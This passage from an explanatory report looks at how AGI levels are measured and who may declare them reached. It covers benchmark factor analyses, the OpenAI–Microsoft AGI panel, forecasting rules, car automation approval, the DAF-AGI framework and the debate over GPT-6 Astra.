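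Much of that was due to release date, because later models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed that trend, the share fell to 77%, still well above the human figure. He also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that found 66%.

The general factor may be getting weaker. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specialising, for example by training models to reason at length or to use tools. That is plausible, but with only seven models in each period, the fall could also reflect which models happened to come out. The figure for later models is 64%, but it is based on only four models and four benchmarks. His statistical tests confirm one general factor but not a second.

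Krakauer also argues that the general factor masks trade-offs, because most of the benchmarks are negatively correlated after he removes it, with an average correlation of −0.24. But removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another. This is because the factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so the remaining scores nearly cancel out across them. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do school mathematics and programming.

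#### What a general factor can't show

A model's scores can be uneven across domains even when a strong general factor explains most of the differences between models. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 in vision. One factor accounts for all the differences between them, yet each scores 50 points lower in vision than in mathematics. A level such as Competent AGI depends on how models compare with people, which the factor doesn't measure.

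It also covers only the abilities tested. Krakauer's core benchmarks include nothing on long-term memory storage, vision or hearing, where GPT-5 had some of its lowest scores. A domain where every model scores zero would add no variation, so it couldn't weaken the factor.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each of several AI systems. The systems have broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differ in overall level. Language, factual memory and social cognition are among the strongest capabilities in most systems, and planning actions is among the weakest. The two Gemini 3 models have the highest overall estimates. If systems have nearly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, one number can rank them well, but it won't show that planning is a common weakness.

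### The best case for keeping levels

The general factor is a good reason to keep some kind of single score. If most of the variation among models lies along one dimension, a score that tracks it is informative, and one score is far easier to remember than ten.

The stronger reason for combining results into one level is that many decisions have only two outcomes. A regulator requires a safeguard or doesn't, and a contract clause takes effect or doesn't. Publishing ten separate scores leaves readers to choose the rule for combining them. A developer could then advertise the 100 for mathematics and put the 0 for memory in a footnote, which is harder to do when the rule for setting the level is fixed in advance.

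A level can require a minimum score for each ability, so that strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. A driving test often has a written part and a road part, and a perfect written score doesn't make up for failing on the road. Chojecki's gates work the same way, and they are the most useful feature of his scale, even if one disagrees with the thresholds. A level defined this way could be a good guide to whether a system has dangerous gaps.

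### The case for publishing profiles

Few uses need every ability, which is the problem with requiring a minimum score on all of them. A profile lets each user apply the minimum rule only to the abilities that matter for a particular job. If drafting a policy memo needs knowledge, writing and reasoning, GPT-5's lowest relevant score is 70. If a personal assistant also has to remember a client's preferences from last week, GPT-5's lowest relevant score falls to 0. Its mean score of 57 is a poor guide to both jobs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* takes a related approach, estimating capabilities with a "soft" minimum that gives weak capabilities more weight than strong ones.

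Gans's model gives an economic reason for this. A user who can't see the pylons must accept or refuse the whole bridge, and should refuse it if their limit is 6 metres. A user who can see them can cross the 2-metre spans safely and avoid the rest. Using a fifth of the bridge is worth more than using none of it. Gans finds that this information is most valuable when a system isn't yet good enough for people to trust it blindly, and becomes less valuable as the system improves.

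A profile can also hide weaknesses because each entry is an average. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning, for example, includes a 0 for adaptation. No published list is detailed enough to show how reliable a system is on one user's task.

Nobody can work out a level without the separate scores, so publishing both takes little extra work. A developer could state the level, the rule that produced it, and the lowest score and which ability it measures. The entry for GPT-5 might list a mean of 57, scores of 50 or above in five of ten domains, and a lowest score of 0 for long-term memory storage.

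## Who has the authority to declare a level reached

A test score can settle whether a system has reached a level only when someone with recognised authority applies the pass mark. Most level schemes don't specify who that is. Feng and colleagues propose a certifying body for their autonomy levels, but Google DeepMind's bands and OpenAI's five stages have no equivalent. Developers therefore announce their own results, and critics reject them. OpenAI and Microsoft made the most serious attempt to settle in advance who decides, because their contract tied large sums of money to the arrival of AGI.

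### OpenAI's board as judge

Willison recounts that when Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI planned to pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft was buying rights that would end at AGI, which nobody had defined in testable terms. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests this was probably an easy concession while AGI still seemed abstract.

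By November 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that the six directors of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover the resulting system. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* lists the six as Altman, two other OpenAI executives (Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

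In favor of this arrangement, Suzy Fulton, a lawyer interviewed by VentureBeat, pointed out that the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, and that most of them were meant to hold no shares in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. He thought a "big dispute" was possible, since Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's purpose.

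The weakness of this arrangement is that a director without shares can still want OpenAI to be free of its obligations, and half of the directors worked there. The board's membership could also change quickly. Later that month the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out then left. Of the eleven directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure*, only Altman and D'Angelo were on the board before the dismissal. The private contract reportedly contained the $100 billion profit test, so it may not have matched the website.

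### The expert panel

OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Microsoft was in a strong position to ask for this. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't finished by the end of the year.

Several rights depended on the verdict, though not all in the same way:

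| Right or duty | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer its models to developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | "until" AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
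| The limit on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI | When OpenAI declared AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, with or without AGI |

The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. An AGI verdict one year earlier would therefore have saved OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion of annual revenue subject to the share. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that.

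The panel couldn't start a case, however, so if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, AGI would not have arrived under the contract. OpenAI would rarely have gained from silence, since it would have kept paying Microsoft, but the limit on computing power gave it one reason to wait. Under the published terms, that limit ended when OpenAI declared AGI rather than when the panel confirmed it. It isn't clear whether the limit would have returned if the panel had then rejected the declaration.

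#### What the companies didn't publish

A week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained that the companies had not clearly defined AGI, set criteria for the panel or said who would sit on it. The companies also didn't publish who would appoint the members, how many there would be, what evidence they would see, how they would vote or how long they would have. They didn't explain whether OpenAI could appeal against a refusal or try again with the same system a month later.

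The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft both had doubts about the term AGI. In August 2025, Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term". Satya Nadella had earlier said that a company claiming its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". An independent panel answers Nadella's objection to companies judging their own systems, but the panel still needs criteria for deciding whether a system is AGI.

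Some of the missing rules probably existed in private. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own terms still stood, including "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026). So the contract contained a definition, but outsiders couldn't apply it or predict how the panel would rule.

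### A date instead of a verdict

Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel.

Foley (2026) concludes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the AGI condition is gone, and Willison reads the terms the same way. They are very likely right about the payments and the exclusivity. But the announcement doesn't mention the confidential research methods, which Microsoft had been due to lose access to in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI. The panel could in principle still be responsible for that verification. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before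 capability alignment* that the public documents don't show whether the panel keeps any function, or why the companies changed the terms. Neither company had publicly named any members in the six months since announcing the panel.

Whatever the motive, the new terms are much easier to apply. An accountant can check whether 2030 has ended or payments have reached a cap without deciding what intelligence is. Those terms are enough for the companies, which only needed to agree on when the payments would stop. A government that wants to impose a safeguard when a system gains a particular capability couldn't rely on such terms, because the capability could arrive years before or after any date it picked.

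OpenAI's website no longer says who decides whether AGI has been reached. In 2023, its page *Our structure* gave that decision to the board. The page now describes the directors and their powers but doesn't mention the decision.

### Rules that forecasters write in advance

People who run forecasting questions face a smaller version of the same problem. If forecasters predict when AGI will arrive, somebody has to decide whether it has. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses written resolution criteria to decide.

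The easier Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can do several tasks, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person (Metaculus, 2023). One is to reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. A harder question, reproduced in a copy titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes tasks that only some people can do. Its Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions.

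Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the harder question, also has a procedure for deciding whether a system qualifies. The system can qualify through a direct demonstration, or through a "confident credible statement by its developers" that it can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The official date is when somebody first described the system in public, so a ruling in June could date AGI to the previous January.

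These few sentences specify more than OpenAI and Microsoft ever published, including who votes, how many votes it takes and what evidence counts. Their weaknesses aren't serious on a website where a wrong ruling loses forecasters some points, but they would matter more if money depended on the answer. A developer's word can be enough evidence. The author picks both of his fellow judges, so he can choose people who already agree with him. "Reliably" has no success rate attached. The Loebner contest has stopped running, so somebody would have to reconstruct a test "of the type" that used to win it.

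The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, and uses its panelists' opinion as the test of whether AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the expert panelists gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition is demanding, since a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but the forecast is about whether the panelists will agree that a system has met it.

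A majority vote of experts is easy to count, and the experts can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the question. But the result depends on who is on the panel. If 49 of 100 panelists think AGI exists and three of the doubters retire, believers then outnumber doubters 49 to 48, without anyone changing their mind or any system improving. So although a survey records expert opinion well, it is a poor way to trigger a provision in a contract or law.

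### Benchmark owners and company auditors

The owner of a benchmark has authority over its scores, but not over whether a model has reached AGI. ARC Prize runs developers' models itself, on games it doesn't publish, so a developer can't announce a result and call it verified. It confirmed GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 but declined to call the model AGI, and no contract or law obliges anyone to follow its opinion on that question.

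Aguilera Briones credits ARC Prize for being a nonprofit, disclosing its prize incentives and publishing its revisions. But ARC Prize's staff design the tasks and decide when to replace them, so they can always postpone a verdict, even if each new version is justified.

The largest AI companies may soon have external auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The reported terms do not give the auditor the task of deciding whether a model has reached a level. An auditor could find that a company follows its own procedures without knowing whether its model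 is a Competent AGI or superintelligent. Auditors could still help whoever makes that decision, for example by confirming that the model the developer submits is the one it sells.

### How a car gets its level

Carmakers declare the level of driving automation themselves, on a scale that has been in use for over a decade. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the scale, has them assign a level according to what they designed a feature to do. According to its standard, J3016, no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when prompted. Two cars with identical sensors and software could be at different levels because one maker tells drivers to keep watching and the other doesn't. Feng and colleagues similarly treat an AI agent's autonomy as a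 design choice.

In many countries, a manufacturer's own declaration that a car is Level 3 isn't enough to put it on the road. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, the first kind of Level 3 feature to have binding international rules. The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, which has the car tested. The tests check whether the car stays in its lane, avoids a stationary vehicle, follows the car in front at a safe distance and copes when another car cuts in. The authority also examines how the manufacturer manages safety. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car has to bring itself to a stop.

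Approval applies to a particular type of vehicle under stated conditions. The first version of the regulation covered speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that pedestrians and cyclists can't use, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. The authority ruled that the car met the rules for lane keeping on those roads, not that it had "reached Level 3".

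A car maker's label doesn't by itself get the car approved by the regulator, but a misleading label is still a problem because drivers may trust the car too much. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. This saves time before a launch but leaves the public exposed to mistakes until somebody notices them.

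The comparison with cars is limited because lane keeping is a narrow task, and a general AI system has no equivalent list of situations. A regulator could write tests for an agent that issues refunds or reads medical scans, but would struggle to write one for "most cognitive tasks". It would probably do better to approve particular uses, as with cars, and let the developer call the whole system whatever it likes. However, that wouldn't help anyone applying a contract or law that refers to AGI itself.

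### Auditing the definition: DAF-AGI

If a rule does refer to AGI, its users need to know whether the definition is fit for a verdict and who controls it. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, offers a framework for this, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI. It doesn't define AGI or rule on any system. It assesses definitions, rating each one high, partial or low on five criteria:

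- Operationalizability: whether the definition can become a test that competent people could apply with the same result.
- Generality: whether it requires breadth, through a fixed set of domains or through tasks the system wasn't prepared for, so that a claimant can't choose favourable tasks.
- Autonomy: whether it states clearly if the system must act on its own. Requiring autonomy and excluding it both rate high, while silence rates low.
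- Reference standard: whether it specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- Stability: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time, with revisions on record and none made retrospectively.

He applied the criteria to five definitions. One is a composite he wrote from common claims: "a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most cognitive tasks". The last is François Chollet's, which equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills and is the basis for ARC Prize's benchmarks.

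| Definition | Operational | General | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, human-level at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
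| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He doesn't add the ratings up, because a total would hide the differences he wants people to see. No definition rates high on everything.

He then applied the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the evidence of 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified only under the composite, and only if everyone accepted the claimant's choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues had placed the systems at Emerging, Hendrycks and colleagues had found gaps in abilities such as memory storage, and the best competition entry on ARC Prize's earlier puzzles had scored 24%. The charter's definition could not settle the claim without evidence that AI had replaced labour. The claim uses the "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues but omits their requirement that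 the system match that adult across the whole range of abilities.

#### Who writes, certifies and revises

The second part of DAF-AGI is an audit that records who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones gives no rating in this part. A company that profits from a verdict may still have written a good definition, and he records the interest without treating it as proof of bad faith.

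The audit covers the Microsoft contract, ARC Prize and two companies' safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds for the companies' own models. The table also includes Metaculus and cars.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the rule | Who rules | Outside check | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's website, 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI's board | None published | OpenAI |
| Contract with Microsoft, October 2025 | The two companies, in private | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | The panel, with no published members | The two companies |
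| OpenAI's safety framework | OpenAI | Its leadership, on the advice of an internal group | None | OpenAI, which publishes its reasons |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic | Anthropic | An ambition to have independent review | Anthropic, with a public log of changes |
| ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Competition open to outsiders | ARC Prize, in public versions |
| Metaculus, early AGI question | The question's author | The author and two experts, if there is a dispute | Public criteria | Not stated |
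| UN Regulation 157 | Governments | A national approval authority | The authority is itself outside the company | Governments |

The columns vary independently. Anthropic's framework is more open about revisions than the Microsoft contract was, but the contract gave an outsider the power to reject a declaration, which is only a goal in Anthropic's framework.

#### One scorer

Aguilera Briones chose and grouped the definitions, wrote the composite and did all of the scoring himself. He acknowledges this, and describes the result as a test of whether the framework is coherent, not of whether it works when other people use it. Nobody has yet checked whether a second person would give the same ratings.

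At least one of his ratings looks doubtful. He rates the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues high on operationalizability because psychologists have standardised such tests for a century. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect scores to differ between testers, so "Partial" seems to fit his own rule better. With that change, the composite claim would still fare worst, but the battery would no longer tie with Chollet's definition.

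Checking this would take little work, since five definitions and five criteria make only 25 ratings. When Cihon's team did something similar with software, the three raters agreed much less on some attributes than on others. A similar result for DAF-AGI would show which criteria need clearer rules.

Aguilera Briones also responds to the objection that his framework is as biased as the definitions it judges. He says that it certifies no system, so he gains nothing from any system passing or failing, and that he publishes his criteria for others to contest. He concedes that choosing the criteria was a value judgment and that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas. His answer seems fair, and it makes an independent trial more important.

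### What a working panel would need

Many of the gaps in the OpenAI and Microsoft panel have known remedies.

The panel would need a written criterion before its members were chosen. Suppose the contract used the charter's definition, and ten qualified experts disagreed about how to read "most" economically valuable work. Six would count hours and four would count tasks, and a particular system would pass only if the panel counted tasks. If the companies drew three of the ten at random, the task-counters would have a majority in 40 of the 120 possible panels, so the system would have a one in three chance of passing, depending on who was drawn. A larger panel would reduce the role of luck, but only by making the more popular reading win more often, and the companies could settle the reading themselves beforehand.

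How panel members are appointed matters most when the parties disagree. In commercial disputes, each side commonly names one member and those two choose the third, or an outside body does if they can't agree. The members would have to disclose shares, consultancy work and research funding from either company, and their fee would have to be the same whichever way they ruled. Metaculus's rule that the author picks his colleagues "in good faith" would be far too weak with billions of dollars at stake.

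Somebody other than the developer should be able to request a ruling. Under the Microsoft contract, one party could postpone a ruling indefinitely by saying nothing. Outside requests would matter even more for a panel that protects the public, because a developer facing new safety duties would have a strong reason not to declare that it had reached the level. A regulator could have the right to refer a system to the panel, or the criterion could require a review whenever a model passed a preset score on an agreed benchmark.

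The panel needs access to the system, including unreleased versions, and money to run its own tests. Reading the developer's results wouldn't be enough, because the test harness, the way cheating is scored and the choice of tasks can each reverse a verdict. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show how hard it would be for the panel to publish its full reasons. It could publish its criterion, votes and scores while keeping the developer's methods secret, and let a second expert read the confidential part of its reasons to check that it supports the ruling.

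The procedure should limit repeat applications, because a developer that keeps applying might eventually be wrongly approved by luck. Requiring a materially changed system or new evidence before another application would reduce this risk. The developer should also be able to appeal errors, such as a broken test, but not get a new panel each time it loses.

The panel also has to know whether it is worse to declare a level reached too early or too late. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for settling claims, and points out that a rule meant to trigger protection early should accept more false alarms. A panel deciding whether Microsoft loses its rights could reasonably demand strong proof of AGI. A panel deciding whether a developer must secure a dangerous model should act on weaker evidence, because an accident could happen while it waits for certainty. The same panel could hear both cases,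 but would need a different standard of proof for each.

Someone must also be responsible for revising the criterion. If a developer can rewrite it after seeing a result, or a critic can demand a harder test each time a system passes, the panel's rulings will mean little. Changes should apply only to later cases, and earlier rulings should remain tied to the version of the criterion the panel used.

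Two companies can agree all this between themselves and renegotiate when it suits them, as OpenAI and Microsoft did twice in six months. Governments that write somebody else's definition into their laws have no part in that negotiation. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. He argues that a country needs enough expertise to examine an imported standard, certify systems against it locally and refuse a revision. Developing that expertise costs much less than building a frontier model, and the country's own regulator would then weigh a foreign panel's ruling as evidence. He doesn't think every country should write its own definition, since shared standards are cheaper and let countries compare results.

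## The same model placed by several schemes

Few level schemes specify who decides whether a model has reached a level, so a model can receive several verdicts. Researchers and companies have given the chatbots of GPT-4's generation at least four, and GPT-6 Astra received more than that within about two weeks of its release in September 2026.

### The chatbots of 2023

The most generous verdict came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University. In a 2023 essay, they argued that large language models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. His reasoning is that predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended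 range of other tasks. Others placed the same generation of models lower:

| Who gave the verdict | Scheme | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Generality alone | AGI | Abilities that nobody had directly trained |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Bands of performance, narrow or general | Emerging AGI | Their own judgment of ChatGPT and similar systems |
| OpenAI executives, July 2024 | Five stages | Level 1, close to Level 2 | None published |
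| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | AGI Score | 27% for GPT-4 | A battery covering ten abilities |

These verdicts hardly disagree about what the chatbots could do. Agüera y Arcas treats the level of intelligence as separate from generality. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Morris and colleagues use the same two dimensions and also class the chatbots as general, at the level they call Emerging AGI. But they think most people use "AGI" to mean something closer to the next level up, Competent AGI. A journalist could therefore cite their paper for either "ChatGPT is AGI" or "ChatGPT is not AGI", depending on whether the journalist keeps the word "Emerging".

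People can also misreport the placement by repeating only part of it. The table in Morris and colleagues' paper lists ChatGPT as an example of Emerging general AI, and the best language models as examples of Competent *narrow* AI for a subset of tasks, such as short essays and simple code. Anyone who copies only the second entry will report that Morris and colleagues judged these models Competent but narrow, which is one band too high on performance and the wrong category for generality. They rated the models Emerging AGI overall because the models were still at that level on most tasks, including mathematics.

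### Level 2 or Level 3?

Two schemes can place OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf, at different levels without contradicting each other. Feng and colleagues list it at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator who can take over at any moment. OpenAI's own ladder puts "systems that can take actions" at Level 3, and Operator fits that wording because it clicks buttons and fills in forms. It isn't clear whether Operator meets the spokesperson's stricter standard of acting for several days.

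If OpenAI redesigned Operator so that users could no longer take over, its level would rise on Feng and colleagues' scale but stay the same on OpenAI's. The product's name is also confusing, because Feng and colleagues call the user of a Level 1 agent an "operator".

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

#### Brockman's "AGI era"

At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes his prediction that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch materials did not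 formally claim that it had, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes.

A reporter asked whether this was an official declaration. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept connected with the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The contract terms announced in April support his claim about the agreement.

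Some press coverage missed these distinctions. The headlines in Axios and Live Science attribute the "AGI era" claim to OpenAI, although it was one executive's opinion. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". That phrase comes from elsewhere in OpenAI's publications, and the charter's definition is about economically valuable work. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, finds that Brockman's statement specified no definition, test or threshold.

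Brockman had come closer to stating a criterion earlier in the year, when he described himself as "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years, and that it would still be jagged but would have a floor, meaning it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

OpenAI's published results don't show that Astra met the standard Brockman described in the spring. Astra clearly improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But Astra still failed more than half of the tasks on AutomationBench, so it was far from being able to do almost any task. Brockman may have had unpublished evidence, or he may have lowered his standard.

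#### Huang's two arrivals

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. He had already announced AGI's arrival in March. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted that earlier claim with recent research papers that found AGI had not arrived and proposed new ways to measure it.

In March, Huang used a modest definition of AGI. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars before it faded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If his March claim was right, AGI couldn't have arrived in September, so either he was wrong in March or he changed the definition without saying so.

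His September post gave no definition. It gave the number of Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra and promised 400,000 more, but neither figure is evidence of what the model can do. The Next Web notes that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that those 400,000 chips are future revenue. That is a good reason to test the claim before accepting it, though it doesn't make the claim false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

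#### The replies

Gary Marcus had responded to Brockman on launch day. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, since he had long argued that AI needs such models. He didn't know how robust that ability was and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He labelled his assessment "VERY tentative". He was harsher in his reply to Huang, whom he accused of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but argued that it still didn't meet conventional definitions of AGI.

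ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, didn't think the public evidence showed that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it by.

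Walsh's challenge is easy to apply but extremely strict. A single trivial failure would rule a system out, whereas Morris and colleagues require success on only "most" cognitive tasks. Plenty of intelligent adults would fail a similar test because they can't do something that a typical child can, such as recognise a tune or tell red from green.

### Astra against seventy years of proposed tests

The AGI Society took a more systematic approach. A week after the launch, it compared the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. They include:

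- the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers can't account for
- the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen
- the robot student test, in which a machine has to earn a university degree alongside people
- Nilsson's employment test
- psychometric tests and procedurally generated environments
- newer work such as METR's task lengths and Google DeepMind's levels.

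For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the comparison lists only "Prior GPT evidence" and no result from Astra itself. The Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

Evidence from earlier models is reasonable for the Turing test, because if an older GPT model could pass for a person in conversation, a newer one probably can too. But the assumption isn't safe in general, because a new model can be worse than its predecessor at particular tasks. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, found Astra worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Both models scored 61 on the company's overall index. Astra also fell in the rankings on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which is probably the closest of these tests to OpenAI's charter.

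Most of Astra's other figures in the comparison come from OpenAI, including 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These benchmarks measure progress but don't set a score that would count as AGI.

Other entries don't apply to Astra under many definitions because they involve physical tasks, and Astra is software that can't make coffee or drive on its own. The Society includes robotics and self-driving cars, and Waymo has compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Marcus and Brundage all leave out physical tasks, so having no results on these tests wouldn't count against Astra under their definitions.

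### Eight tasks out of ten

The test that Marcus and Miles Brundage devised has both a pass mark and judges. It began as a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed that if AI systems could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus would give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chose. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to one that Marcus chose. They drew the tasks from three levels of human ability:

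- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- The most proficient people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

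The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a pass requires at least two from the third, which almost nobody could do. A lawyer who also wrote excellent software and obituaries would still need to win a major literary prize and an Oscar, or match another pair of achievements from that group. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems right if the test is a definition of AGI.

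But the parties to the bet agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for generality, not that a general system must achieve them. Passing would be a good reason to believe that a system is general, but failing could mean only that it can't write a prize-winning screenplay. By citing the list in his reply to Huang, Marcus showed that Astra hadn't met one demanding standard for AGI, which doesn't establish that AGI hasn't arrived. The four tasks for ordinary adults make a better objection, since a system that failed all of them would hardly match people across most cognitive tasks.

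On launch day, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and he wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on them. The public evidence bears on at least two, both of which somebody could test now. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but those are small grid puzzles, and Marcus's task covers almost any new video game. Astra also helped to formalise and verify OpenAI's proposed proof about fluid flow, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

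Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the panel of judges, whose members have broad discretion over words such as "engaging" and "Pulitzer-caliber". The tasks don't all have to be done by one system, though using ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The judges also have to decide whether a task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has attempted it. The panel could therefore rule that AI can do a task without having seen it succeed. This protects Brundage from losing because a task had no commercial value, but it also leaves the panel to forecast a result that a test could have measured.

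### Forrester's "competent AGI"

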